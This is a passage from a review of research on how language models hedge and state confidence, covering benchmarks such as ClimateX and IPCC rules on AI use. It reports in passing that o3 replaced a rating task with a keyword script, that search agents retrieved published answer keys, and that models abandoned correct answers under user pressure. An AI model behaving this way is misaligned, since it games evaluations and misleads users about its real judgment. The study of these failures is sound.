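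The ranking of hedges by accuracy also varied between subjects. Even if "fairly certain" answers were right more often than "probably" answers in law, a user couldn't assume the same in medicine. Chance may explain some of this, since the rankings included any hedge that a model had used at least 10 times, and with 10 answers the margin of error is about 23 points. But when Liu and colleagues raised the minimum to 50 and then 100 answers, the average rank correlation hardly changed (0.23 and 0.21).

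In a separate run, the models gave a number from 0 to 100 instead of a hedge. The average error for numbers was 16.60 points, much higher than for hedges when the dataset stayed the same. But the hedges had an advantage, because the researchers had worked out what each one meant from questions with known answers, while they took the numbers exactly as the models gave them. Even so, hedges did worse than numbers for six of the seven models when the dataset changed. For GPT-4o, numbers did better even within a dataset.

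Liu and colleagues also fault the models for having so few hedges for extreme doubt, but this criticism seems mistaken. Only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had a common hedge whose answers were right less than 10 percent of the time. Random guessing is right half the time on yes-or-no questions and a quarter of the time on questions with four options. If the answers given with a hedge were right less than 10 percent of the time, the model would do better by switching to any other answer.

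Some of the 17.73 points in the main result probably come from the format of the questions rather than their subject. Three of the datasets used yes-or-no questions, and the others had four or five options. Answers marked "I'm guessing" should therefore be right 50 percent of the time in some datasets and 20 or 25 percent in others, even if the phrase means the same thing in all of them.

### Hedges scored by internal confidence

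Hedges can reasonably be judged by how sure the model was, as well as by how often it was right. In the opening example, the model may have been just as sure of its policy answers as of its physics answers, and wrong more often only because it knew less about policy.

Liu and Cohan (2026; a different Liu) tested this possibility in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They replaced accuracy with internal confidence, which they estimated from how often a model's repeated answers agree. The model answered each question once and then 20 more times, and a second model compared each new answer with the original sentence. Each comparison scored 0 for agreement, 0.5 for an unclear case and 1 for a contradiction. Internal confidence is 1 minus the average score.

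For example, if 14 of the 20 new answers agree with the original, 2 are unclear and 4 contradict it, the average score is 5 ÷ 20 and the internal confidence is 0.75. The internal confidence of "likely" in a dataset is then the average over all the sentences that contain it:

MIC = (1/S) × Σ conf(s)

MIC stands for marker internal confidence, S is the number of sentences with the hedge, and conf(s) is the internal confidence in each one. Internal confidence doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true, so a model that repeats the same mistake 20 times has an internal confidence of 1.

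Liu and Cohan applied the measure to 13 models and 11 datasets. They asked the models to hedge precisely, with at most one hedge per sentence, and turned off extended reasoning where they could. The errors in the table are average distances, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a hedge's internal confidence in one dataset and the model's internal confidence in individual sentences that use that hedge. Confidence always varies somewhat from sentence to sentence, so even a perfectly steady hedge would have some error. The increase from the first column to the second is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

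| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, different dataset | Rank correlation | Rank correlation without unhedged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
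| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The error rose for every model when the dataset changed, and more than doubled for GPT-5. Gaps in knowledge can't fully explain this, because the same hedge also accompanied different levels of internal confidence.

Gemini 3.1 Pro looks much steadier, partly because its hedges hardly differed from one another. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of its hedges' internal confidence was only about 8 percent of the average, compared with 16 percent for GPT-5. If "possibly" and "very likely" both go with an internal confidence of about 0.9, the error will be small in every subject, but readers will learn almost nothing from the choice of word.

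Liu and Cohan's figures for Qwen3 32B show how much the meaning of a single hedge can vary between datasets. The table includes SimpleQA (hard factual questions), HaluEval (spotting false statements), MMLU (many academic subjects) and SciQ (science exam questions).

| Hedge | SimpleQA | HaluEval | MMLU | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Likely | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
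| Might | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Possibly | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

"Possibly" in a science answer went with far higher internal confidence than "likely" in an answer to a hard factual question. More reassuringly, the model used "probably" and "likely" as near synonyms, and "possibly" went with lower confidence than "likely" in all 11 datasets. "Might" was less dependable. Its confidence was well below that of "likely" in three of these datasets but slightly above it in SimpleQA.

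Question format could also matter. SciQ questions have four options while SimpleQA questions are open-ended, so a model is more likely to repeat an answer by chance on SciQ.

### Why the rankings looked stable

Liu and Cohan found that most models' rankings of hedges became much less stable when "no hedge" was removed from the list. With it included as if it were one more hedge, 11 of their 13 models had a rank correlation of at least 0.68, well above the 0.37 of the best model in the 2025 study. Without it, GPT-5's correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.33, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.76 to almost zero. Only Llama 3.3 70B and one small Qwen model showed no decline.

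A small example shows why one item can matter so much. Suppose two datasets share only "likely", "possibly" and unhedged answers, and unhedged answers always rank first. The rank correlation is 1 if the two hedges keep their order and 0.5 if they swap places. If the order of the hedges were random, the correlation would still average 0.75. The same effect occurs in real datasets, but it is weaker because they share more hedges.

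So the models were much more consistent about whether they hedged than about which hedge they chose. A reader could still take any hedge as a reason to check the answer, without trying to rank "probably" against "I believe".

Even an unhedged answer may not have a stable meaning. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how models should handle sources that contradict what they learned in training, groups two models' claims by hedge and reports how often each group was correct.

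| Wording | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| No hedge | 58.7% | 61.1% |

Accuracy fell in the expected order, which suggests that three broad levels of confidence may be reliable even where a finer ranking is not. But unhedged claims ranked in the middle for accuracy rather than at the top. They also made up 67 percent of the Qwen model's answers and 29 percent of the Llama model's, so readers could learn little from the absence of a hedge in either case. These figures all come from a single dataset, so they don't establish whether the order would hold in another subject.

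### Weights fitted to each hedge

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, instead gave each hedge a weight from 0 to 1, chosen to predict from the hedges alone whether an answer was right. Their algorithm averages the weights of all the hedges in an answer, then adjusts the weights until correct answers tend to have high averages and wrong answers low ones. They used 300 training questions for each dataset.

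The table shows some results for medical exam questions (MedQA) and science exam questions (SciQ). The last column shows the average probability that people assigned to the same phrase in earlier psychological studies. A dash means the phrase has no value in the lists for that column.

| Phrase | GPT-3.5 Turbo, medicine | GPT-3.5 Turbo, science | GPT-4o, science | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretty sure | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | – |
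| Almost certain | – | 0.880 | 0.677 | 0.920 |
| I think | 0.908 | 0.720 | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| Very likely | – | – | 0.355 | 0.853 |
| Likely | 0.997 | – | 0.000 | 0.655 |
| Not completely confident | 0.003 | 0.760 | – | – |

Taken at face value, these are the largest differences in the literature. For the same model, "not completely confident" was an almost perfect sign of a wrong answer in medicine but a fairly good sign of a right one in science. GPT-4o's "likely" had a weight of zero.

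There are two reasons not to take these weights at face value. The algorithm fits all the hedges in an answer together, so one hedge's weight depends on the others around it, and a weight of zero for "likely" does not mean that every answer containing it was wrong. More importantly, 300 questions are very few for dozens of phrases. If a phrase occurs in only one answer and that answer is wrong, the algorithm will tend to push its weight towards zero. In GPT-4o's list, eight phrases, including "because", "typically" and "very likely", have exactly the same weight of 0.355, which would be unlikely if there had been enough data to estimate each one separately.

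Duan and colleagues expected rare phrases to be a problem, so their algorithm also pulls the weights of similar phrases together. But it measures similarity by overlapping text, not meaning, and "likely" and "unlikely" overlap a great deal. The weights worked better with more training data. Their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, rose from about 0.52 with 100 training questions to about 0.60 with 500, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

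Another result from the same paper is sturdier because it doesn't depend on any single phrase. Before fitting weights, Duan and colleagues scored GPT-4o's answers with the probabilities that people assign to each phrase. In science, these scores predicted correct answers better than two standard methods that don't use hedges. On school arithmetic, the AUROC was 0.41, so readers who took the hedges in their ordinary sense would have done slightly worse than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The 0.41 is imprecise because GPT-4o makes few mistakes in school arithmetic. Still, a hedge with one fixed meaning seems unlikely to help in one subject and mislead in the other.

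The weights transferred fairly well between models. Weights fitted to one model's science answers had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.72 on another's. The models evidently hedge in some of the same ways, at least in science. A similar test between subjects would have been more useful here.

### Harder questions or different habits?

The simplest explanation for all of this is that some subjects are harder for the models than others. In the 2025 study, when a model did badly on a dataset, its answers were less accurate with almost any hedge. The accuracy of answers with a given hedge had an average correlation of 0.76 with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset. Liu and Cohan found a weaker version of this pattern for internal confidence, with correlations above 0.6 for about half of the models they tested but only 0.07 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

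But a subject's difficulty doesn't justify the inconsistency. Suppose a model's "likely" answers are right 80 percent of the time in every subject and its "possibly" answers 40 percent of the time. In physics it uses "likely" 300 times and "possibly" 100 times, for an overall accuracy of 70 percent. In policy, a harder subject for the model, it uses "likely" 100 times and "possibly" 300 times, for an overall accuracy of 50 percent. Each word keeps its meaning because the model uses the weaker one more often in policy. The accuracy of answers with a given hedge falls only when the model doesn't switch to a weaker hedge often enough.

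*Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) supports a more hopeful reading. It compares confidence scores for general, academic and medical questions. Accuracy fell as the questions became more specialised, but the scores separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well within each dataset. So a model's scores may show which of its medical answers are less reliable without showing that its medical answers are less reliable overall than its history answers. If so, someone could correct its hedges separately for each subject. But the paper tested confidence scores, not hedges, and the evidence on how well hedges rank answers is less encouraging.

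Difficulty also can't explain why the ranking of hedges changes if it lowers the accuracy behind every hedge by a similar amount, because the order would then stay the same. Liu and colleagues compared an easy and a hard mathematics dataset and found rank correlations of 0.38 for one model and 0.26 for another. Both are low, but higher than the same models' averages across all seven datasets (0.12 and 0.11). This suggests that a change of subject disturbs the ranking more than a change of difficulty alone, but the evidence comes from only one pair of datasets and two small models.

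Liu and colleagues think that the models' preferences among hedges change with the kind of question. In line with this, hedges were less reliable within datasets that mix subjects, even when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. The average error was about 16 points for MMLU and 14 for a general reasoning dataset, compared with 6 to 10 points for mathematics, medicine and law. (The reasoning dataset had only 229 test questions, so some of its error may be chance.)

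Some preferences probably come from how people write in each field. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) counted hedges in newspapers, books, scientific papers and online comments, and found that the most common hedges differed between kinds of text. Hedges that were common in these texts also tended to be common in six commercial models' answers. This would be expected if models learn to hedge from their training data, but nobody outside the companies knows whether that data included these texts.

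They then asked each model 100 questions per subject from MMLU. Both the models' hedges and their numerical confidence were much better calibrated in some subjects than in others, though some of this variation must be noise because the samples were small. A separate test shows that hedging can easily change for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to the models in different social settings. The models almost always expressed some uncertainty when the prompt cast them as a citizen talking to a monarch, but most did so much less often in a neutral setting.

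Models sometimes take their wording from the question. Medical exams often ask for the "most likely" cause of a patient's symptoms. In one failure that Duan and colleagues analysed, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered such a question by naming the wrong disease as the "most likely" cause. Their method counted this as a sign of high confidence, although the model may only have been repeating the exam's phrase. Their medical list for GPT-3.5 Turbo also includes "choice", "increased risk" and "best course of action", which aren't hedges.

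Liu and Cohan had a similar problem with "often". They counted it as a hedge when GPT-5 wrote that colder oceans are "often" more hostile to algae, but the word can simply describe how frequently something happens. If such words are more common in one subject than another, counting them as hedges will wrongly make the hedges in that subject look inconsistent.

### Are stronger models steadier?

In the 2025 study, the more accurate a model was overall, the less the accuracy behind its hedges varied between datasets (a correlation of −0.88 across the seven models) and the more stable the ranking of those hedges was (0.75).

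The 2026 results are more mixed. In the Qwen3 family, the error across datasets fell steadily with size, from 0.26 for the smallest model to 0.13 for the largest. The larger Llama model also did better than the smaller one. But GPT-5 had the same error as GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its family, and a larger error than GPT-5 mini. By another measure, GPT-5 did better than both, because its hedges that appeared in every dataset varied less than theirs. Across all 13 models, the correlation between accuracy and error was −0.53, so more accurate models tended to have lower error, but not always.

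Stronger models may also appear more consistent simply because the tests have become too easy for them. If a model is right 95 percent of the time in every dataset, the accuracy of the answers it gives with a common hedge can hardly vary between datasets, even if it uses the hedge inconsistently. The inconsistency could return with harder questions. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to give each model questions that it gets wrong about equally often in every subject.

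In newer tests, frontier models mostly give their confidence in numbers instead of words. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) covers models that answer questions by searching for evidence. GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90 to 100 percent. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5 percent, but only 82.9 percent of them were right. When the evidence was harder to find, the figures were almost the same (98.4 and 81.4 percent). Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence over a wider range. A model that gives 98 percent for nearly every answer is consistent in a sense, but readers can't use its confidence to tell which subjects it is weak on.

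*ConfidenceBench* (2026) finds that newer models are not always better calibrated. It grades models' answers to multiple-choice questions by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst with 0.367. Opus was too cautious on all four types of question. Users can allow for an error that always goes in the same direction much more easily than one that changes from subject to subject.

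### Hedges that nobody asked for

In the main experiments on hedges, the prompts told the models to hedge, which ordinary users rarely do. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave five open models 142 factual questions and told them only to answer accurately and concisely. Each question came in a complete version and in one that left out an essential detail, such as which chief or team it was about.

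Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0 percent versus 40.2 percent), but hedging distinguished right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.56. No hedge appeared in 75.3 percent of the wrong answers. That figure depends on how Sadi and colleagues defined a hedge. They counted only more obvious signs of doubt, such as "I think" or "might", and grouped answers containing "likely" or "generally" with plain statements.

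The five models got 57.4 percent of specialist questions wrong and 34.0 percent of general ones, and the gap was similar for each model. Since most wrong answers had no hedge, an unhedged answer was probably much less reliable on a specialist topic than on a general one. However, more than half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, a dataset full of popular misconceptions, so they may have been harder because they were misleading rather than because they required specialist knowledge.

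### From short questions to scientific text

Answering short questions with known answers is very different from scientific assessment. The models in these experiments mostly answered from memory, in a sentence or two. An IPCC author has to weigh dozens of studies that partly disagree, and many of the resulting findings can't be checked for decades. Liu and colleagues deliberately left out longer text because the confidence of a whole passage depends on more than its individual hedges, and Liu and Cohan left longer reasoning and writing to future work.

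The difference could help or hurt. A model given the relevant studies may hedge more sensibly than one that relies on memory, because it can base its hedges on the strength of the evidence. But a paragraph may contain four claims and two hedges, and readers first have to work out which hedge belongs to which claim. Measuring marker confidence would then require a correct verdict on each claim, and those verdicts aren't available when an assessment begins.

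None of these experiments measured marker confidence in long scientific text, but two other papers study how models read and write such text. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) had a model, GPT-OSS 120B, judge how strongly research abstracts state their findings. The model rated claims as weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in formal sciences such as mathematics. These ratings may accurately reflect how people write in those fields, but the paper also raises the possibility that a model could use the topic itself as a clue to certainty. Such a model might state a well-supported finding about household behaviour less confidently than an equally well-supported finding about ice, simply because the first came from social science.

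Hedges in scientific prose can also have causes other than doubt. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) examines whether models weaken claims because they anticipate criticism, even when the material gives them no reason to. A weaker claim may correct an exaggeration or preserve a real limitation, but it may also introduce a doubt that isn't in the source. If a large, careful trial shows that a drug reduces headaches and a model writes in its summary that the drug "may reduce" them, the summary is more cautious than the trial but less accurate.

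## Can language models read and assign the IPCC's own terms?

To summarise an IPCC report, a model has to interpret "likely" as the IPCC defines it. Helping to write one is harder, because the model has to weigh the evidence for a finding and choose between, say, "medium confidence" and "high confidence". Recent models are fairly good at translating words like "likely" into numerical probabilities. It is still unclear whether they can choose the right confidence level, mostly because the main test has an unreliable answer key and the answers are online.

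### Putting a number on a word

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models for the probability conveyed by each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranged from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to small open models, and each answered ten times per expression. The researchers compared these answers with average human answers from an older review of 20 studies.

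The models put the expressions in the same order as people do, and nearly all of them agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give the other eight higher probabilities than people do. People's average numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 and the models' to about 96, so the models were about 5 points higher per word. For "very likely" and "very unlikely", the difference was little more than 1 point.

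A shift of 5 percentage points hardly matters for a term like the IPCC's "likely", which covers 34. Models and people differed much more on "possible", which models put at about 51 percent and people at about 37. Duan and colleagues also found that models attach less doubt to "possible" than people do. People disagree among themselves about the word, with some answers near zero and others near 50 percent, so the IPCC was wise to leave it off the likelihood scale.

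Petridis and colleagues warn that a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may imagine a lower risk than the model used the word to express. This warning holds only if models choose words the same way they interpret them. To check this, the researchers gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase meant. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was 4.5 points away from the original number, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 6.6 points away. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points, and four of the smaller models did worse.

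When the researchers asked for a short explanation as well as a number, each model's ten answers usually varied less, but the models disagreed more with one another and the upward shift remained. Some explanations were badly wrong. In one trial, GPT-OSS 20B gave "almost certain" a probability of 1 percent because it had estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt.

These results are encouraging for frontier models, but the experiment tested the words on their own, so it can't show whether a model reads "likely" the same way in physics and in economics. The models also didn't have the IPCC's table of definitions, which anyone using a model on an IPCC report could paste in.

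### When the model doubts the statement

Readers of a real sentence can confuse the author's confidence with their own. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 94 people and ten models, the newest of which was GPT-4o. The people and models read sentences of the form "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and estimated how probable Maria thinks it is. They knew nothing about the boss's pets, so they had only the word "likely" to go on. Seven of the ten models matched the typical human answer better than individual people did on average.

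The researchers then replaced the pet examples with trivia, using both true and false statements. If Maria thinks it likely that Lima is the capital of Chile, she is wrong, but her "likely" should still mean the same thing. Yet the six best models gave numbers averaging 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones. For "possible", the gap reached 49.5 points. People showed the same tendency, but much more weakly. In a further test with 400 school science statements, nine of the ten models had gaps of about 6 to 17 points.

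ChatGPT also did this when it wrote headlines. Given two passages that both called a conclusion "probable", it wrote a confident headline about human-caused climate change and a much weaker one about vaccines causing autism. These headlines misreport how sure the imaginary scientists were, although many readers would prefer such headlines because the vaccine claim is false.

The same problem could arise with an IPCC report. A model that rates a finding about household behaviour as implausible might interpret its "likely" as weaker than "likely" in a finding about sea level, even if both author teams followed the Guidance Note exactly. The effect would presumably be smaller than in the trivia test, because few IPCC findings are plainly false. It may also have shrunk since 2024. Petridis and colleagues tested newer models, but not with statements that a model could rate as plausible or implausible,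 so their results don't show whether it has.

### Guessing the experts' confidence level

The main test of the harder skill is ClimateX (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023), a set of 8,094 sentences from the three Working Group reports of the Sixth Assessment. Each sentence originally ended with a confidence level in brackets, which was hidden from the models for them to guess. They had four levels to choose from, because "very low confidence" hardly ever occurs in the reports.

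The test set contains 300 of these sentences: 50 rated low confidence, 100 medium, 100 high and 50 very high. The model's task is to name the level that climate scientists gave each sentence. The prompt includes the sentence and its source, the Sixth Assessment, but no studies or chapter text.

In June 2023, GPT-4 chose the correct IPCC confidence level 47.0 percent of the time after seeing four examples, and 44.3 percent without them. Cohere's Command XL scored 31 to 32 percent, and three volunteers with a college education but no scientific training scored 36.2 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent, but answering "high" every time would score 33 percent, slightly below the volunteers and above Command XL.

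To see the direction of the errors, Lacombe and colleagues scored the levels from 0 (low) to 3 (very high) and averaged each model's answers. The table shows GPT-4's averages with four examples.

| Level the IPCC's authors gave | WGI sentences | WGII and WGIII sentences | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (3) | 2.40 | 1.88 | 1.98 |
| High (2) | 2.03 | 1.81 | 1.88 |
| Medium (1) | 1.49 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
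| Low (0) | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.06 |

The models were overconfident about low and medium findings, as Lacombe and colleagues stress, but GPT-4 also underrated the strongest ones. It recognised only 5 of the 50 "low" sentences and 9 of the 50 "very high" ones, and its ratings over the whole test were just 0.1 too high on average. Anyone who is unsure and guesses near the middle will produce this pattern, because every mistake about a "low" sentence has to be an overestimate. Command XL was overconfident overall, with ratings about 0.7 too high on average. Overrating weak findings is probably the more harmful mistake, since a policymaker may act on a tentative claim as if it were established.

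The Working Group columns allow a comparison between fields. All three models separated the confidence levels better in WGI than in the other two groups, with or without examples. The gap between GPT-4's average scores for "low" and "very high" sentences was 1.3 levels in WGI and 0.85 in the other two groups. Perfect scoring would give a gap of 3.

Lacombe and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included the WGI report. It came out in August 2021, a month before GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data ended, while the other two reports appeared in 2022. However, a month is a short time for the report to have entered the training data. They also mention that the data may have covered physical climate science more than adaptation or mitigation. A third possibility is that WGII and WGIII authors assigned their levels less consistently, or for reasons that aren't evident from a single sentence,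 in which case even a very good judge of evidence would score lower on their sentences.

The samples are too small to settle this. Only ten of the "very high" sentences came from WGI, so if GPT-4 had rated three of them one level lower, its average rating for them would have dropped from 2.40 to 2.10. Only 35 of the 300 sentences came from WGIII, and the results pool them with WGII's, which hides any difference between ecology and economics. Researchers could at least test the first explanation with a model trained after 2022, because it could have seen all three reports. But the later papers on ClimateX seem to give only overall scores.

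### Longer reasoning and search

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, tested newer models on the same 300 sentences. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 48.7 percent. Another run, *LLMs Performance Evaluation*, included GPT-4.5-preview and had a top score of 51.33 percent. With 300 sentences, the margin of error is almost 6 percentage points, so neither result is clearly better than GPT-4's 47 percent in 2023. There seem to be no published ClimateX scores for the leading models of 2026, which may do much better.

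The 2025 paper also varied the limit on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) Gemini 2.5 Flash could use to reason before it answered. Accuracy was 41.7 percent with no reasoning and rose to 45.0 percent with a limit between 64 and 192 tokens. It then fell to 35.7 percent at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7 percent at the maximum of 24,576. The model's overconfidence grew from 6 to 21.3 percent as the limit rose from 0 to 384 tokens.

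The researchers repeated this with 1,053 substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer, in categories such as "probably carcinogenic". Accuracy fell from 66.9 to 62.4 percent as soon as the model began to reason, and was 62.2 percent with the maximum amount of reasoning.

Lacombe and colleagues conclude that more reasoning consistently makes the ratings worse. That is too strong for the climate sentences, where the longest reasoning did exactly as well as none. It is safer to conclude that longer reasoning didn't help this one model. This is hardly surprising when the model has only a sentence to reason about. If the answer depends on how many good studies exist, the model can't find that out by thinking longer about the wording.

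Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7 to 89.3 percent, and Flash's from 45.0 to 88.3 percent. The researchers infer that the models mainly lack access to evidence and can nearly always choose the right level once they have it, but another explanation is much less favorable to the models.

### Finding the answer instead of judging it

The IPCC's reports are free online, and the confidence level is printed after each sentence. The dataset is also public, and its page, *IPCC Confidence in Climate Statements*, describes a copy with every sentence's level, report and page number. A model that searches for a test sentence may therefore find it along with the correct confidence level. Lacombe and colleagues describe no step to prevent this.

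This happens in other tests too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied models that search the web while answering medical exam questions. In one older set, the main model they tested found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online. Once it had found an answer, its accuracy was above 95 percent on most sets. For 60 of 100 questions sampled from another set, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer.

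Leaks raised overall scores in that study by no more than 4 percentage points, far less than the 40-point jump on ClimateX. But the medical models could already answer many of the questions, and most of the answers were harder to find than a sentence in a famous report. The 89 percent could still come partly from real evidence. To check, someone could rerun the 300 sentences with the IPCC's reports and all copies of the dataset blocked, and publish the search logs.

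Turning off search doesn't fully solve the problem, because models trained after 2022 may have memorized some of the levels from the reports. The wording of a sentence also gives clues. When Lacombe and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 to rate all 300 sentences at once, it instead wrote a short program that chose levels by keyword, such as "high" for "very likely" and "medium" for "suggest". The program scored 40.7 percent, about 8 points below the best model without search. A small language model that the researchers trained on the other ClimateX sentences scored 53.7 percent, more than any of the large models without search. It had no more evidence than they did, so it had presumably learned how IPCC authors phrase findings at each level.

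Some of these clues are legitimate, since "very likely" with no stated confidence level does imply strong evidence under the Guidance Note. But a model that relies on such clues won't be able to assign a confidence level when it is given only the studies, without the IPCC's sentence about them.

### Uneven labels as an answer key

Even if every model answered honestly, ClimateX would measure agreement with the IPCC's authors, who may not have applied the confidence levels evenly across fields. If they did not, a model could agree with them more by being less consistent.

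Suppose the test contained 50 findings from WGI and 50 from WGIII, all with equally strong evidence, and WGI had rated its findings "medium confidence" while WGIII had rated its findings "high confidence". A model that judged the evidence consistently and answered "medium" every time would score 50 percent. A model that had learned each group's habits would score 100 percent. The benchmark would rank the inconsistent model first, and training models to do well on it would teach them the inconsistency. Nobody has shown or ruled out a difference this large between the Working Groups.

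Even within one field, the Note lets two teams choose different confidence levels for the same evidence and agreement, so some of the "correct" answers could easily have been different. This limits how well anyone can score by judging the evidence, and the limit is unknown because no climate experts have taken the test. Lacombe and colleagues admit that even experts might not do well.

Ratings from cancer research suggest that expert disagreement could keep the ceiling on accuracy fairly low. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts appraised the same papers on whether microbes cause cancer. For 19 of the 96 ratings on a scale, such as how reliable a paper was, no two experts agreed. More often, one expert was a single level away from the others. On a scale with only four levels, being one level off counts as a wrong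 answer. If IPCC authors would disagree about as often, a score of 89 percent would be suspiciously high.

### A fairer test

Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) came closer to a fair test in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*. They used the US National Climate Assessment, a government report with a confidence scale similar to the IPCC's. For each key message, the report has separate passages on the evidence, the research gaps, and the reasons for the confidence level. The researchers extracted 770 claims and gave them to 19 open models, first alone and then with these passages added one at a time.

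When users asked neutrally, more context generally improved the models' accuracy. A model that always answered "high" would have been right on 53.9 percent of the claims. Given only the claims, Mistral 7B got 52.9 percent right and Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, got 54.2 percent, so these scores are not evidence of skill, even though they are higher than GPT-4's on ClimateX. The scores with all three passages are also hard to interpret, because the last passage explains the authors' choice and usually contains the official terms. The fair test is the one that gives the model the evidence and the research gaps without that last passage.

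The same experiment shows why the question has to be neutral. When a user said that other researchers favoured a different level, Mistral's accuracy on the bare claims fell from 52.9 to 4.3 percent. Adding the evidence passage raised it to 38.1 percent under the same pressure. Gemma 3 12B became easier to sway when given more information, with its accuracy under this pressure falling from 26.9 percent on the bare claims to 16.6 percent with the evidence and 11.7 percent with the research gaps as well. These are small and medium-sized models, and larger ones may be harder to sway.

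In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 open models to grade the evidence for clinical claims on a four-level scale, showing them only the claims. Their median accuracy was 22.2 percent, slightly worse than guessing. But the answer key merged three grading systems, and about 96 percent of the graded claims came from single trials, whose grades depended on how each trial's quality ranked against the others in the collection. A model could not work out that ranking from one sentence. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity reached 47.1 percent, though it relied largely on wording and didn't carry over from one grading system to another.

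A fairer test of models on the IPCC's terms would need findings that no model has seen. The Seventh Assessment will supply thousands of them when each report comes out, and researchers could use them to test models whose training had already ended, with search turned off. The models should get the underlying studies or neutral summaries of them. The chapter's own account of the evidence is less suitable, because authors who have settled on "high confidence" will tend to describe the evidence in a way that reveals the rating.

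Several experts, including some from other fields, should rate the same material without seeing the published confidence level. Their combined rating would be a better answer key than one chapter team's choice. Each field should also have similar numbers of findings at each level, so that a model can't score well by always answering "high". *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) balanced its medical questions by certainty of evidence.

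The models should also be allowed to give no confidence level. The Note sometimes requires this, but ClimateX contains only findings that have a level, so testing on it can't show whether a model assigns one when it shouldn't.

The model's results would then need to be compared with how often individual experts match the experts' combined rating in each field. Suppose a model matches the combined rating for 72 percent of WGI findings but only 45 percent of WGIII findings. If individual experts match the combined rating about 75 percent of the time in both fields, the model has a problem with mitigation research. If they match it only 47 percent of the time in WGIII, the model does about as well there as they do, and the difficulty comes from the evidence or the scale.

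## What happens to confidence terms when AI helps write an assessment?

IPCC authors are supposed to choose confidence levels themselves. AI can still change those levels indirectly by affecting which studies the authors find, how they record the results and what readers eventually see.

### What the IPCC allows

The clearest rules so far are for the Special Report on Climate Change and Cities, the first report of the AR7 cycle. According to the IPCC's briefing for its 2026 workshops, its authors may not use AI to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. They may use it for tasks such as searching, translating and organising data, if they document the use and verify the results. A seven-page table lists common uses as permitted, "use with caution" or prohibited. Every chapter team must declare its AI use, and support staff check all submitted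 material for AI use.

The UN Environment Programme set stricter rules for its latest *Global Environment Outlook*. It excluded generated text from manuscripts and required authors to get approval before using generative AI for anything else.

The IPCC's member governments don't seem to have adopted a policy on AI for all its reports. They approved a workshop on AI and other new methods in February 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). The workshop took place a year later, and its host, the University of Reading, reports that it produced recommendations for the IPCC to consider. In March 2026 the governments postponed a review of the IPCC's Principles and Procedures, which would have been a natural place for rules on AI.

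The IPCC's October session broke down over the AR7 timetable and the budget (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). It was due to resume on 1–3 December with only those two items on the agenda (Bomzan, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, 2026).

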